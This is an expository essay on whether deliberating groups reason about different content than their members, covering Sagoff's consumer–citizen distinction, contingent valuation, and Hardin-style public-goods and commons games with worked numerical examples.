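# Do deliberating groups reason about different contents than their individual members?

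## What it means for a group to reason about something different

Juries, parliaments, company boards and the panels that set safety limits all make decisions on behalf of a group. Philosophers, economists, political scientists and psychologists study how people reach such decisions, and how the reasoning behind them relates to the reasoning each person would do alone. These researchers repeatedly observe that people often support rules that none of them follows until the rules are in force, but disagree about why.

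The usual illustration is smog. In "The Back of the Invisible Hand", the first chapter of *Collective Action* (1982), the political scientist Russell Hardin imagines a city that could clear its air if every driver paid for an antipollution device. A referendum to make the devices compulsory would pass almost unanimously. But the smog would stay if buying them were voluntary and too many drivers were "narrowly rational", by which Hardin means efficient at securing their own interests.

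The case has a close historical parallel. In 1970 Phil Myers, president of the Society for Automotive Engineers, supported that year's Clean Air Act, arguing that individual consumers would not choose to spend more on cleaner cars, as Ann Johnson recounts in *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*. Myers presented himself as a spokesman for the industry, so his argument is weak evidence of what drivers thought. In *The Politics of Auto Emissions*, Margolis extends the point to manufacturers, who have little reason to care about exhaust when buyers have little reason to care, even if everyone would be better off if everyone cared.

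One such driver does not buy the device when the choice is hers, but votes for a law that makes her buy it. Perhaps she reasons about something different in the polling booth than in the showroom. To test that idea, we first need to define "something different".

### Five ways for content to differ

The content of a piece of reasoning is what it is about. It has five parts: the question, the options under comparison, the standard for choosing among them, the agent who is to act, and the premises. A group can reason better than its members without reasoning about different content. For example, three accountants who check a column of figures together may catch an error that one of them would have missed, but they are all adding up the same column.

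A change of question is the easiest to spot. The environmental philosopher Mark Sagoff once asked his students about a ski resort that Disney wanted to build in a near-wilderness part of Sequoia National Park. Many said enthusiastically that they would visit it. When he asked whether the government should permit it, almost all said no. Keat (1994), in *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment*, retells the exercise and doubts the lesson Sagoff drew from it, but the students' answers still illustrate a change of question. A student can give both answers without contradicting herself, because whether she would visit the resort is a different question from whether it should exist.

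A group can have different options from its members even when they share the same concern. The philosopher Steven Vogel lives 35 miles from his job, in an area with no public transport, and would like to emit less carbon. As Vogel (2015) explains in *Responsibility in the Commons*, he can either drive to work or lose the job. His community can run a bus, which he cannot do alone, however carefully he reasons.

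The standard for accepting an answer can change while the question stays the same. Suppose a man reads about a burglary trial in the newspaper and concludes that the defendant did it, since that seems likely. If he were on the jury, he would face the same question with the same two answers, but it would no longer be enough that guilt seemed likely. A courtroom also rules out some considerations. Keat, discussing a jury example of Sagoff's, points out that we find it absurd to settle a verdict by the jurors' wishes because we already accept criteria for guilt that don't include them.

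Whether the agent in an intention is "I" or "we" is harder to see from outside. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* reports an example by the philosopher John Searle in which people sitting on the grass run for shelter when it starts to rain. Each independently has the intention "I am running to shelter". If they are instead actors performing the same dash as a scene in a play, their movements are the same, but each acts on an intention that begins with "we" and derives his own part in the scene from it.

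Finally, premises are the facts and assumptions used in the reasoning. Suppose four members of a family all favour an island holiday until one of them mentions that the ferry crews are on strike, and they choose the mountains instead. The family, the brochures and their liking for sun are the same, and only what they know has changed. Much of what meetings accomplish is a change of premises like this one, which should not be mistaken for a change of values.

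In real cases, more than one of the five parts usually changes at once. A juror's rules of evidence, for instance, both raise the standard and exclude some premises. So the claim that a group "reasons about something different" means little unless the person making it specifies which parts differ.

### Wanting, judging, and two ways to settle a matter

This debate relies partly on a distinction between preferences and judgements. A preference is what a person wants or would choose, whether or not they can justify it to anyone else. A judgement is a claim that something is true or right, and other people can ask for the reasons behind it. "I'd like a cabin by that lake" expresses a preference, while "Nobody should build on that lake" expresses a judgement. Sagoff (1998), in *Aggregation and Deliberation in Valuing Environmental Public-Goods*, holds that people who speak about environmental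 policy are mostly making judgements, which he describes as opinions about "what we ought to do as a society".

The line between preferences and judgements is not sharp. Keat observes that shoppers commonly choose a product because they judge that it will do them good, and they can be wrong about that. A preference may therefore rest on a judgement, but it is still a preference because the person who holds it doesn't have to defend it to anyone. Many economists also use "preference" for any ranking. Stephen Marglin, an economist whom Sagoff quotes in *At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima* (1981), wrote that people's market and political "preference maps" are inconsistent. Sagoff describes much the same conflict as one between preferences and judgements. The choice of words matters because inconsistent sets of preferences have to be weighed against each other, rather than answered as a judgement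 would be.

The other pair describes two ways of turning many views into one decision. Aggregation combines separately held preferences or judgements by a rule, such as a vote or an average. Deliberation is an exchange of reasons among people who must reach a common decision. A postal ballot with no discussion involves only aggregation, while a jury usually deliberates before voting.

Groups can aggregate judgements as well as preferences, and they can deliberate about either. Judges at a diving competition score each dive without conferring, and a formula aggregates their judgements. Friends who argue about where to eat are deliberating, but much of what they bring to the argument is preference. In 1998, Sagoff proposed that research on environmental values move away from adding up private preferences and towards informed, jury-like discussion. That would change both the material and the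 procedure, so if the results came out differently, researchers would still have to find out which change was responsible.

### Public goods and two games

Clean air is a public good because people can enjoy it whether or not they helped pay for it. People can therefore free ride, enjoying the good while leaving others to pay. Garrett Cullity's *The Free Rider Problem* sets out the reasoning that tempts them to do this. If the others are producing the good, I will have it without contributing. If they are not, my contribution will not bring it about. Either way, I am better off keeping my money. When enough people reason like this, the good is never produced. Cullity notes that this is still a free rider problem, although nobody is free riding because there is no good to enjoy.

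Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, often model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story about two prisoners in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. Similarly, when there are more players, each prefers not to cooperate, whatever the others do, but would rather have everyone cooperate than no one. The best outcome for any player is to be the only one who doesn't cooperate, and the worst is to be the only one who does.

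In an assurance game, each player prefers to cooperate if the others do, and not otherwise. The economist Amartya Sen named the problem, and in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967) he compared it with what he called the isolation paradox, a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Doubt about the others is what prevents cooperation in an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player would do better by holding back even if she were sure the others would cooperate.

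Jean Hampton argues in *Free-Rider Problems in the Production of Collective Goods* (1987) that there are several kinds of free rider problem, though many writers treat them all as prisoner's dilemmas. Cullity gives a case that supports her. Someone who lives under a police force that millions of people pay for may be tempted to dodge his share. If there were no police, the same person might do well to join a few neighbours in a local vigilante group and contribute a real share himself. Whether holding back is his best choice depends on what the others do, so he is not in a prisoner's dilemma, but the police force still has a free rider problem.

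The driver could be in either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. If she is narrowly rational in Russell Hardin's sense, she would rather keep her money even when every other car in the city has the device. She votes for the law because she is better off if everyone pays than if no one does, and the law would not exempt her alone. Vogel's driver would gladly pay for a catalytic converter if she could be certain that the others would too, but she declines to buy one alone because a single clean exhaust does nothing for the air. (Vogel uses the prisoner's dilemma to explain this sort of failure, but his driver fits the assurance game better.) Neither driver buys the device voluntarily, and both vote for the law, so their conduct alone does not show which game they think they are in, let alone what they were reasoning about.

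### Two comparisons that are easy to confuse

People who say that groups reason differently may be comparing a group's reasoning with its members' reasoning, or one person's reasoning in a public role with the same person's reasoning in a private role.

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argued that a group does not believe something merely because most of its members do. In an example of hers reported by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a company has a committee on office dress and another on the new telephone system, and by coincidence the same people sit on both. All of them think spandex unsuitable for the office, and all of them know that the others think so. The dress committee may well hold that view as a committee, but the telephone committee has no view of spandex. A group can also believe something that none of its members believe. A body of politicians may vote for a ban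 under pressure from constituents when not one of them privately favours it, and observers will then say that the body believes in the ban. Some people reject these conclusions. Angelo Corlett has defended the simple view that a group's beliefs are those of its members, and others treat all talk of what a group believes as a figure of speech.

The comparison between roles can be made within a single person who has more than one role. Sagoff uses himself as an example. He speeds on the highway and also wants the police to enforce the speed limit. He came to hold both attitudes without group deliberation or new reasons from anyone else.

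The driver's vote is the same kind of case as Sagoff's speeding. In a secret ballot each voter decides by herself, and the referendum then aggregates the decisions. If her reasoning changed between the showroom and the booth, it changed in her own head, before any group had concluded anything. Showing that people reason differently in different roles does not settle whether *deliberating* groups reason about different things from their members. People might change their standard whenever they take up a public role and then learn nothing further from talking to each other. Talk might also alter their reasoning a great deal in meetings where nobody thinks of the public good.

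A test needs to separate the effect of people's role from the effect of the group. Suppose a researcher finds that a panel of residents wants stricter pollution limits than the same residents' shopping would suggest. The residents changed roles and also joined a group, so she cannot tell which change made the difference. To isolate the effect of the role, she should ask the same person both the private and the public question, much as Sagoff did with his students. To isolate the effect of the group, she should ask each resident the public question before the panel meets and compare those answers with the panel's decision.

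### Two explanations of the driver's vote

Sagoff argues that the driver shops as a consumer, to get what she wants for herself, and votes as a citizen, based on her view of what is right for the community. The rival explanation, which draws on Russell Hardin and the ecologist Garrett Hardin, author of "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968), is that she wants the same things when she shops and when she votes, but a binding rule removes the disadvantage of cooperating alone.

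Both explanations allow that some of the content of her reasoning changes between the showroom and the voting booth. In the showroom, she can buy the device or not, and everyone else's exhaust stays the same either way. In the booth, she chooses between a city where all cars carry the device and one where most do not. If the law is enforced, she also has a new premise, that other drivers will comply. The explanations disagree about the standard she uses to rank her options in the booth. The Hardins hold that she can use the same wants she had in the showroom, while Sagoff thinks that she sets those wants aside and asks what the community ought to do.

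## Sagoff's claim that citizens judge what the community should do

Sagoff's 1981 essay opens with a quarrel in Lewiston, New York, near where the federal government had buried radioactive waste from the atomic bomb programme. Parents at a conference there had learned of leukaemia among local children and were terrified. Officials replied that smokers ran greater risks than people who live near waste sites. One speaker suggested that townspeople who knew the facts would choose, in a free market, to live near the waste. The residents did not see what this prediction about their market choices had to do with their complaint. They wanted to know why they should bear the danger and whether the sacrifice was legitimate.

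Sagoff turned this complaint into a general argument about environmental policy, which he developed in the article "Values and Preferences" (1986), the book *The Economy of the Earth* (1988, second edition 2008) and his 1998 paper on aggregation and deliberation. Put in order, it has six steps:

1. Most people act as consumers in some settings and as citizens in others.
2. The two roles can lead the same person to favour opposite policies.
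3. What someone puts forward as a citizen is a judgement, which may be correct or mistaken.
4. The amount someone would pay for an outcome shows how much she wants it, within her means. It does not show whether her judgement is correct.
5. An analyst who prices a citizen's judgement and adds it to the prices of other people's wants is therefore treating one kind of thing as another.
6. A community should settle such questions by arguing about the public interest and then voting, and not by adding up what people would pay.

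### Two roles in one person

Sagoff supports the first two steps largely with admissions about his own conduct. He speeds but wants the police to stop speeders. He once had a couple of tickets fixed, which saved him fifty dollars, and then helped vote the corrupt judge out of office. He buys drinks in disposable bottles but urges his state senator to outlaw them. He hates the bus, yet votes for candidates who promise to tax petrol to pay for public transport.

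These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because the disadvantage of cooperating when others don't could explain most of them. The legal scholar Daphna Lewinsohn-Zamir explains such gaps in roughly this way. The Colorado squawfish, a river fish, is harder for her to explain. Sagoff applauds the law that protects it although he has "no earthly use" for the fish. If he is right about himself, he isn't supporting the law to get something he would like but can't get by acting alone.

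Sagoff describes the citizen's question in the first person plural. In 1981 he writes of goals that "we would set for ourselves collectively as citizens" and of the power to "act as a nation". One natural interpretation is that he believes in collective agency, meaning that the community is itself an agent that reasons and acts. But when he draws on Immanuel Kant to explain what a value is, he describes an individual who judges as a member of a community and is "a judge of values, not a mere haver of wants". So a citizen asks a different question from a consumer, applies a different standard and has a different agent in mind, because the community will act.

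Sagoff comes closest to showing a group with a judgement of its own when he discusses American safety law. In 1970 Congress told the Secretary of Labor to protect workers from toxic substances as far as feasible. In 1977 the Secretary cut the permitted level of benzene, which causes cancer, from ten parts per million to one. The oil industry objected that the benefits to workers did not equal the costs, and the courts struck the standard down. In a 1981 case about cotton dust, however, the Supreme Court held by five votes to three that regulators acting under the same law did not need a cost-benefit analysis, because Congress had already chosen to put a safe workplace first. Sagoff takes such laws to express "collective judgments". They show that a legislature can adopt a standard other than efficiency, but not how its members reasoned, since a member could have voted for the law to please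 the unions.

### The charge of a category mistake

Environmental economists often put a price on judgements with a survey method called contingent valuation. The survival of a rare butterfly has no market price, so researchers ask people how much they would pay for a policy that protects it, and count the answers as benefits of the policy. The rationale comes from the economist John Krutilla, who argued in 1967 that the loss of a species distresses some people who never expected to see it, so its survival benefits them in a way that market prices don't reflect. Sagoff points out in *At the Monument to General Meade* (2000) that if every American would pay a dime for the butterfly, this method values it at millions of dollars, a figure environmentalists can set against industry's.

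Sagoff objects that the survey question is about a policy, but the economist records the answer as a benefit to the respondent. He gives the example of a seminar he taught near the Gettysburg battlefield, where he provoked the class by proposing that the National Park Service auction the site. One student protested that the Service ought to honour what the soldiers did there. Still playing the economist, he promised that a survey could take her willingness to pay into account. She replied that she had said what society ought to do and had implied nothing about her own well-being.

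Keat reports that Sagoff, in *The Economy of the Earth*, calls the economist's error a category mistake. The term comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, whose example was a visitor to Oxford who sees all the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is, thinking it is one more building. Sagoff thinks the economist similarly treats "we ought to protect this river" as one more want, like wanting a cheaper car.

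In the jury analogy, a court would make this error if it asked jurors which verdict they preferred before they heard any evidence, then calculated the net benefit of convicting and of acquitting. The calculation could be accurate and still have no bearing on whether the defendant committed the crime. Sagoff makes the same point with arithmetic, arguing that three will not become the square root of six however much people would pay. He is happy to let markets decide how many yo-yos to make, because he thinks that question has no right or wrong answer apart from what people want.

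Sagoff also points out that economists who hold that policy should be efficient don't offer to pay for that belief. They give reasons for it and expect officials to weigh them. He asks why workers and environmentalists should have to name a price for their beliefs when economists do not. This is a good argument against anyone who says that every value judgement is merely a preference, since that person's own advice would be merely a preference too. An economist can answer it by openly defending efficiency as a moral view. Keat thinks that cost-benefit analysis does rest on a moral view, a utilitarian one that favours whatever satisfies the most preferences. He adds that citizens might debate that view and adopt it. They would then be reasoning as citizens, even though they had chosen to base policy on what people want as consumers.

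### What a refusal to name a price can show

Many people who take these surveys refuse to name any finite sum. Some object to the question, and others say that the river or the forest has infinite value. Sagoff concludes that the question was absurd, whereas supporters of the method, according to Keat, tend to conclude that the survey needs refining, or that the respondents are irrational or trying to manipulate the result.

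Keat accepts that Sagoff's account fits some refusals to name a price, but he separates two reasons for refusing. One person may think that polluting the river is wrong, regardless of who enjoys the river. Another may love walking beside it and feel that no sum of money compares with that pleasure, just as she would refuse to price a friendship. The second person is still talking about her own good. Her refusal is a problem for the economist because it shows that not everything we want has a price, but in her case the economist has not mistaken a judgement for a want.

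A third possibility is that people have no settled preference to report, because they seldom have to think about what a species is worth to them in money. The economist Richard Cookson raises this point in *Welfare Economic Dogmas* (1996), a reply to Sagoff's article "Four Dogmas of Environmental Economics" (1994). He suggests that better surveys might help people work out what they want from unfamiliar goods. We cannot tell from a refusal alone which of the three explanations is correct.

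In 2000, Sagoff cited evidence about how people reach their answers. Schkade and Payne analysed what respondents said as they worked out how much they would pay for an environmental regulation. Ethical considerations came up often and significantly affected the amounts. Blamey and colleagues likewise concluded that citizens' judgements about social goals, more than consumer preferences, dominate answers about preserving the environment. These findings support Sagoff better than the refusals do because they cover people who did name a sum, and a respondent who writes down twenty dollars can mean it as a fair share of something the community ought to do.

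### Can economists leave the judgements out?

Cookson sets out the dilemma that Sagoff poses for welfare economics, which evaluates policies by their effects on people's welfare. If economists count citizens' judgements along with everything else people would pay for, they can no longer say that satisfying those preferences makes people better off. If they leave the judgements out, they ignore what Sagoff considers the most important matters in environmental policy.

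Cookson chooses to leave them out. Welfare economics should measure welfare, he argues, and politicians and the public should consider other values separately and "on their own terms". He thinks Sagoff's criticism would be fatal only if economists meant their calculations to make the decision, when the purpose is to inform it. He also finds it hard to believe that people's health and incomes are minor considerations in environmental policy. (The two men were on good terms, and Cookson thanks Sagoff for helping to improve the article.)

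In this defence, Cookson admits that existing surveys cannot separate what people want for themselves from what they think is right, and that even if they could, welfare theory would have no way to compare the two. If so, the surveys produce a number that mixes both kinds of answer, which is close to Sagoff's complaint.

In 2000 Sagoff described a question that would separate people's personal preferences from their judgments about society. It would tell respondents to ignore what is right or wrong for society and state only what they would pay for the personal satisfaction they expect if the battlefield survives. He presented it to his class as an imaginary questionnaire, to show how far real ones are from measuring benefits. He also denied that willingness to pay measures even personal welfare, arguing that richer people are no happier than others once they have met their basic needs. But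 this doesn't follow, because a rich woman may be no happier overall than a poor one and still get more pleasure from the things she would pay more for.

Many economists would avoid the dispute by dropping the reference to welfare. Kenneth Arrow, a founder of modern social choice theory, allowed each person to rank the states of society by whatever standards she thinks relevant, selfish or moral. On that view, the student's judgement about Gettysburg is part of her ranking. Sagoff answers with an invented visitor who wants the Park Service to rebuild a Stuckey's, a roadside family restaurant, on the spot where General Longstreet attacked, because he thinks Longstreet may have eaten there. If only the amount he would pay matters, his proposal counts for as much as a historian's. Arrow's framework can represent the disagreement between the visitor and the historian, but not the fact that one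 of them is mistaken about history, which a deliberating group would normally want to know.

### Keat on what citizens value

In all of Sagoff's examples, the consumer wants the ski resort, the car or the disposable bottle, and the citizen wants to protect nature. Keat thinks this pattern is misleading because Americans also share a belief that consumption is part of a good life for everyone, and that a good society offers plenty of it. That belief is as much about the community as the love of wilderness is. Keat therefore proposes that Sagoff's classroom exercise should ask students to consider everyone else who would enjoy the resort, as well as whether they would enjoy it themselves. A student who then favoured the resort would be no more selfish than one who opposed it, and both would be answering as citizens.

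If Keat is right, the conflict that Sagoff places between a person's two roles also arises within the role of citizen. This barely weakens the claim that citizens ask a different question, but it means we cannot tell from someone's answer whether she is judging as a citizen. One voter might support a new airport because it would bring cheap holidays to families who have never had one, which is a judgement about the community, while another might oppose it only because the noise would disturb her sleep.

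Sagoff's 2000 essay comes closer to Keat's view, though it does not mention him. When a student argued that the government should promote prosperity, Sagoff agreed that an agency may have to pursue a moral aim, such as reducing pollution, only in ways that allow the economy to prosper. He suggested that it might cut pollution until further cuts would make unemployment and inflation rise steeply. In that proposal, prosperity is something the public values and has to balance against clean air.

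Keat's other objection is to Sagoff's account of how citizens reach good answers. In *The Economy of the Earth* Sagoff follows the philosopher Richard Rorty, who held that a debate is rational when its participants have certain virtues, such as tolerance, a willingness to listen and a reliance on persuasion over force. Keat replies that these virtues do not settle which reasons are relevant. People could have a perfectly courteous debate about whether schools should teach creationism and never accept that the scientific evidence matters. Scientists do better because they share standards for judging theories, including predictive power, simplicity and consistency with other theories. These standards can conflict, and no formula resolves the conflicts, but they limit what counts as a reason.

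This objection also applies to the jury analogy, which depends on a court's rules of evidence. A public meeting about a ski resort has no such rules. Sagoff relies instead on the shared values of the American nation, including its respect for wild nature, and Keat answers that those values also include a taste for consumption. People who want to replace the economist's sum of preferences with discussion therefore still have to say what the discussion should be about. Polite discussion does not ensure that a group considers the public interest, or that its members mean the same thing by it.

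### Reasons in private life

Sagoff's third step relies on the idea that value judgements can be correct or mistaken in much the way factual ones can. Some economists deny this, and infer that preferences are all there is to measure. Lenman (2000), in *Preferences in their Place*, thinks this dispute need not be settled. Even if moral statements only express the speaker's attitudes, a man who thinks it wrong to electrocute sheep will give as his reason that it hurts them, not that he would prefer people not to do it. His attitude may explain why he holds the view, but the view is about the sheep. So Sagoff can keep the distinction between judging and wanting without claiming that there are moral facts.

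Lenman's account also applies to private decisions, which is a problem for another part of Sagoff's view, the contrast between a consumer who merely wants things and a citizen who judges. In one of Lenman's examples, Vito is deciding whether to send his mother chocolates. He considers that they would please her, not that sending them would satisfy a desire of his, although it would. The contrast is therefore too sharp, because people consider reasons when they shop too. If Vito later votes on a sugar tax, he still considers reasons, but they now include what the town should do and how the tax would affect people other than his mother.

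Lenman thinks the serious case against cost-benefit analysis is political and concerns who should decide, and by what method, when reasonable people disagree. He allows that such analysis can usefully inform a debate, as long as the people debating also decide when to use it. He quotes the philosopher Donald Hubin's remark that people might be willing to pay to live in a society that settles some questions without cost-benefit analysis.

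### Does the change need a group?

If Sagoff is right that citizens reason about something different, deliberating together may not be the cause. Sagoff formed his view of speed limits without a group, and most of the other people in his evidence also hadn't deliberated when they asked what the community should do. By Sagoff's account, the student at Gettysburg "blurted out" her judgement before any classmate had offered an argument. The survey respondents whose answers were full of ethical considerations were reasoning as individuals, and being asked about a public policy seems to have been enough to make many of them answer as citizens.

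A person can make the kind of judgement Sagoff describes on her own. A defender of Sagoff might say that her judgement is still social, because she puts it forward as something that other members of her community could accept. That fits his description of judgements, but she doesn't have to meet the other members to ask herself whether they could accept her view. She needs to see herself as a member of the community, which she can do alone.

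Sagoff wrote in 2000 that the point of deliberation is to separate more reasonable proposals from less reasonable ones by argument and evidence. He quotes two legal scholars who suspect that survey respondents mostly give offhand opinions. His example of how deliberation should work is Gettysburg, where the Park Service had planned a $40 million visitor centre, with a 500-seat food court, not far from where Lincoln gave his address. After senators objected, the Service held public meetings and consulted people who knew the history of the battlefield, then chose a site where no soldier had fallen. Sagoff credits the meetings, though the senators may deserve some of the credit. Either way, the Service had been asking a public question from the start. It gained a better site and the historical knowledge to recognise it, which changed its options and its premises.

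Sagoff's argument gives reason to think that people can reason about something different when they take up a public question. It gives much less reason to think that group deliberation changes the question again. A panel's decision could differ from its members' separate answers for another reason, such as the rule it uses to reach agreement. Howarth and Wilson argue in *A Theoretical Approach to Deliberative Valuation* that groups that decide by consent may depart systematically from the sum of their members' values. Trials of valuation panels provide evidence about how much the discussion itself contributes.

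## Hardin's claim that institutions change what cooperation costs

On Sagoff's account, the driver applies one standard in the showroom and another in the polling booth. The rival explanation is that her standard stays the same but her options differ. It combines ideas from two writers named Hardin. The ecologist Garrett Hardin described how people who share a resource ruin it, and proposed that they agree to force one another to stop. The political scientist Russell Hardin used game theory to show why people with selfish wants would vote for such an agreement.

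### Herdsmen, polluters and parking meters

In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), Garrett Hardin describes a pasture open to all. Each herdsman considers what he would gain by adding one more animal to his herd. He keeps all the money from selling the animal, so Hardin puts the gain at nearly +1. The extra grazing harms everyone who uses the pasture, but the herdsman bears only a fraction of that loss. Every herdsman reasons the same way, so they all keep adding animals until overgrazing ruins the pasture.

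Polluters make much the same calculation as people who take resources from a commons, although they add waste to it instead. A factory owner's share of the harm from his waste costs him less than cleaning it up would. Air cannot be divided into private plots as pasture can, so Hardin looks to laws and taxes that make treating waste cheaper than discharging it.

Hardin has little faith in appeals to conscience. He points out that no one tries to prevent bank robberies by appealing to the robbers' sense of responsibility. A city can discourage long parking without forbidding it, by using meters and fines to make staying increasingly expensive. He calls such measures coercion because he prefers a candid word, and the only kind he recommends is "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". His example is taxes, which people grumble about but support because they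 recognise that voluntary taxes would favour "the conscienceless".

Russell Hardin's work explains why a majority of herdsmen would vote to limit their herds, even if each considered only his own gain.

### Ten people and a common pot

Suppose ten people each have 10 units of money. Each can keep the money or put it into a pot. An organiser triples whatever is in the pot and divides it equally among all ten, including those who put in nothing.

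A contribution of 10 is tripled to 30 and split ten ways, so the contributor gets back 3 and ends up 7 worse off whatever the others do. If everyone pays, each person ends with 30, compared with 10 if nobody does. If nine pay and one doesn't, the holdout ends with 37 and the payers with 27. In this prisoner's dilemma, someone who wants as much money as possible keeps her 10, and if all ten reason as she does, they miss the 30 each could have had.

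The ten could instead vote on a rule under which the organiser deducts the money from everybody. Each voter gets 30 if the rule passes and 10 if it fails, so all ten vote yes. Each still wants as much money as she can get, but the vote does not offer the outcome she would like best, 37. Cullity, whose account draws on Russell Hardin's, writes that such a vote leaves only "provision for all or provision for none". It turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem, in which people only have to settle on an option they all prefer.

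The ballot leaves out arrangements that exempt some people, but including them would not change the result, according to a theorem in Russell Hardin's *Collective action as an agreeable n-prisoners' dilemma* (1971). The outcome in which all pay and all benefit is a Condorcet choice, meaning that it would win a majority vote against each of the other realizable outcomes in turn. In the ten-person example, the votes go as follows.

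| Number who pay | Each payer ends with | Each holdout ends with | Vote for "all pay" against this outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 | 10–0 |
| 4 | 12 | 22 | 10–0 |
| 6 | 18 | 28 | 10–0 |
| 7 | 21 | 31 | 7–3 |
| 8 | 24 | 34 | 8–2 |
| 9 | 27 | 37 | 9–1 |

Each holdout saves 10 but costs everyone, herself included, 3. With three holdouts, each of them saves 10 and loses 9, so they prefer this to everyone paying. With four, each would lose 12, so even the holdouts would prefer that everyone paid. So at most three of the ten can prefer an outcome with exemptions, and they lose the vote. The same limit holds if people can make partial payments, because a person gains only if her own shortfall is more than three-tenths of the total shortfall, and this can be true of at most three people at once.

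The word "realizable" matters when cooperation yields less. If the organiser added only 50% to the pot, everyone would end with 15 when all paid. If four people paid and six did not, the six would end with 16 each, so this arrangement would beat "all pay" by six votes to four. The four payers would end with only 6 each, and they would never accept this voluntarily because each could be sure of at least 10 by refusing. But a majority with the power to bind everyone could impose it on them. Cullity mentions a libertarian worry of this kind, that a state with the power to solve free rider problems can also do much that the need to solve them would not justify.

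A smaller group could also try to cooperate without a vote. If four of the ten pay, they get 12 each, which is more than the 10 they started with, but the six who don't pay get 22. Cullity observes that such a subgroup cannot punish the free riders by stopping, because stopping would hurt its own members. The subgroup also has its own free rider problem, since any one of the four who dropped out would get 19.

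The binding rule has to be enforced. If the organiser cannot deduct the money, she can fine people who keep it. If she catches every holdout, a fine of 8 is enough, because it outweighs the 7 that a holdout gains. If she catches only half of them, the fine has to be more than 14. Garrett Hardin's parking meters work in the same way, changing what it costs a driver to act on his wants without changing the wants themselves.

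Cullity recounts that John Stuart Mill used the same reasoning in 1848 to defend a legal limit on working hours. Suppose that all workers would be better off with a nine-hour day than a ten-hour one. Each would still gain by working a tenth hour if most of the others stopped at nine, so they can have the shorter day only if the law forbids the longer one. Cullity's most extreme case is a thief who can make himself invisible. Even he would want a state that forces people to be orderly, because without order they would produce nothing for him to steal. Since purely self-interested people can also want a common rule, voting for one is apparently poor evidence of public spirit.

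Russell Hardin did not think that people always behave like the ten in the example. *Collective Action* examines why people choose to act together in situations where the models predict that cooperation will fail. His theorem shows only that selfish people *could* vote for the rule, so the vote alone does not prove that they stopped being selfish.

### People who care but expect their effort to achieve nothing

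In *Consumer preferences, citizen preferences, and the provision of public goods*, the legal scholar Daphna Lewinsohn-Zamir argues that people have the same ranking of outcomes when they shop as when they vote, and that where public goods are concerned, this ranking already includes a good deal of concern for others. They do not act on that concern in the market because of what she calls "hopelessness", the expectation that their own efforts will come to nothing. Voters do not have this reason to hold back, so their votes can show a concern they had all along. She models the situation as an assurance game.

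The ten-person example needs two changes to fit her account. First, the money is lost unless at least eight people pay, much as a city's air stays dirty until most cars have the device. Second, each person values a unit that someone else receives at half a unit of her own. If the other nine are paying, a member's 10 units bring 3 to her and 3 to each of them, which she values at 16.5 in total, so she pays. If fewer than seven others are paying, her money is lost, so she keeps it. All ten might be willing to pay if the others did, yet keep their money because each doubts that enough others will pay. A binding rule removes that doubt, and they vote for it.

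Both changes are necessary. Without the threshold, somebody who cared this much about the others would pay regardless of what they did, because her 10 would always bring benefits that she values at 16.5. With the threshold but without the concern, she would pay only when exactly seven others did, because only then would her payment meet the threshold. This second case is close to what the philosopher Luc Bovens calls a Voting Game, which he presents as a model for public goods problems. He argues that the stories he examines fit it better than a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game.

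The result in the pollution device example depends on its details. Vogel's driver would willingly spend $300 on a catalytic converter if the others did too, so a law doesn't require her to do anything she was unwilling to do. The psychologist Robyn Dawes describes a similar purchase in *The Commons Dilemma Game*, with a different result. One car makes no appreciable difference to the pollution whether or not the others buy, so nobody gains by buying, though everyone would prefer that everyone buy.

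Dawes's observation is a problem for the assurance reading. Even if the driver knows that every other car in the city now has a converter, adding one to hers will make no noticeable difference to the air. Concern for the air, even on other people's behalf, therefore gives her no more reason to buy one than she had before. If she buys one anyway, she presumably wants to do her share or thinks it unfair to leave the cost to others. She can have the same motives in the showroom and the voting booth, as Lewinsohn-Zamir's account requires, but they are closer to those of Sagoff's citizen than to those of someone who merely wants good results for more people.

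She also holds that how much people consider others depends more on the nature of the good than on the process that supplies it. They think more about other people when the good is clean air than when it is a pair of shoes. If so, a researcher who asked about clean air in a shop and about shoes at a town meeting would find that the answers depended more on the good than on the setting. Sagoff would expect the person's role to matter more.

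Beliefs about other people play a similar part in more recent work on climate change. Fallucchi, Fares and Manzoni (2025), in *What Drives Inaction on Climate Change?*, review evidence that people do little about the problem despite widespread concern. They trace behaviour partly to beliefs about what others do and expect. When those beliefs are accurate, people who will cooperate if others do can sustain cooperation. But the review also finds that support for climate *policy* is limited. Hopelessness alone does not explain this, since a law would bind everyone. Voters may think that one country's law is as futile as one driver's converter, or they may care less than they say.

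### Whether an agreement is coercion

Vogel accepts that people need a guarantee about one another before sacrifice makes sense, but he objects to calling that guarantee coercion. He argues that the law lets the willing driver reach a goal she already had, and that a community does not coerce its members when it decides together to do what they all think is right.

Whether Garrett Hardin is right depends on which game people are in. The word "coercion" suits the original ten, each of whom would keep her 10 if she could get away with it, but it doesn't fit the assurance version well, because there each person wants to pay as long as the others do. Baylor Johnson (2003), in *Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons*, takes the sensible view that some people may need coercing and others will cooperate willingly, so Hardin's choice of word is a matter of taste. Hardin also asks only for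 a majority, so those who voted against a law and must obey it can fairly complain of coercion, even if everyone else agreed willingly.

Vogel's more interesting argument is that the two prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma are in trouble because they can't talk. If they could, they could promise each other not to confess, and the promise would create a new obligation. Each could then rely on the other's word instead of treating the other's behaviour as a fact to predict. The group would also have a premise that neither prisoner had alone, namely that they have agreed not to confess.

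He adapts a thought experiment from the philosopher Jonathan Glover to show that organisation affects blame. A hundred invaders enter a village where a hundred starving people each have a bowl of a hundred beans, and every invader takes one bean from every bowl. No single theft does noticeable harm, but the villagers starve, and since the invaders planned it together, we blame them all. If a hundred hungry strangers each did the same thing, unaware of one another, Vogel thinks we would be much less ready to blame them, though the village would lose just as many beans.

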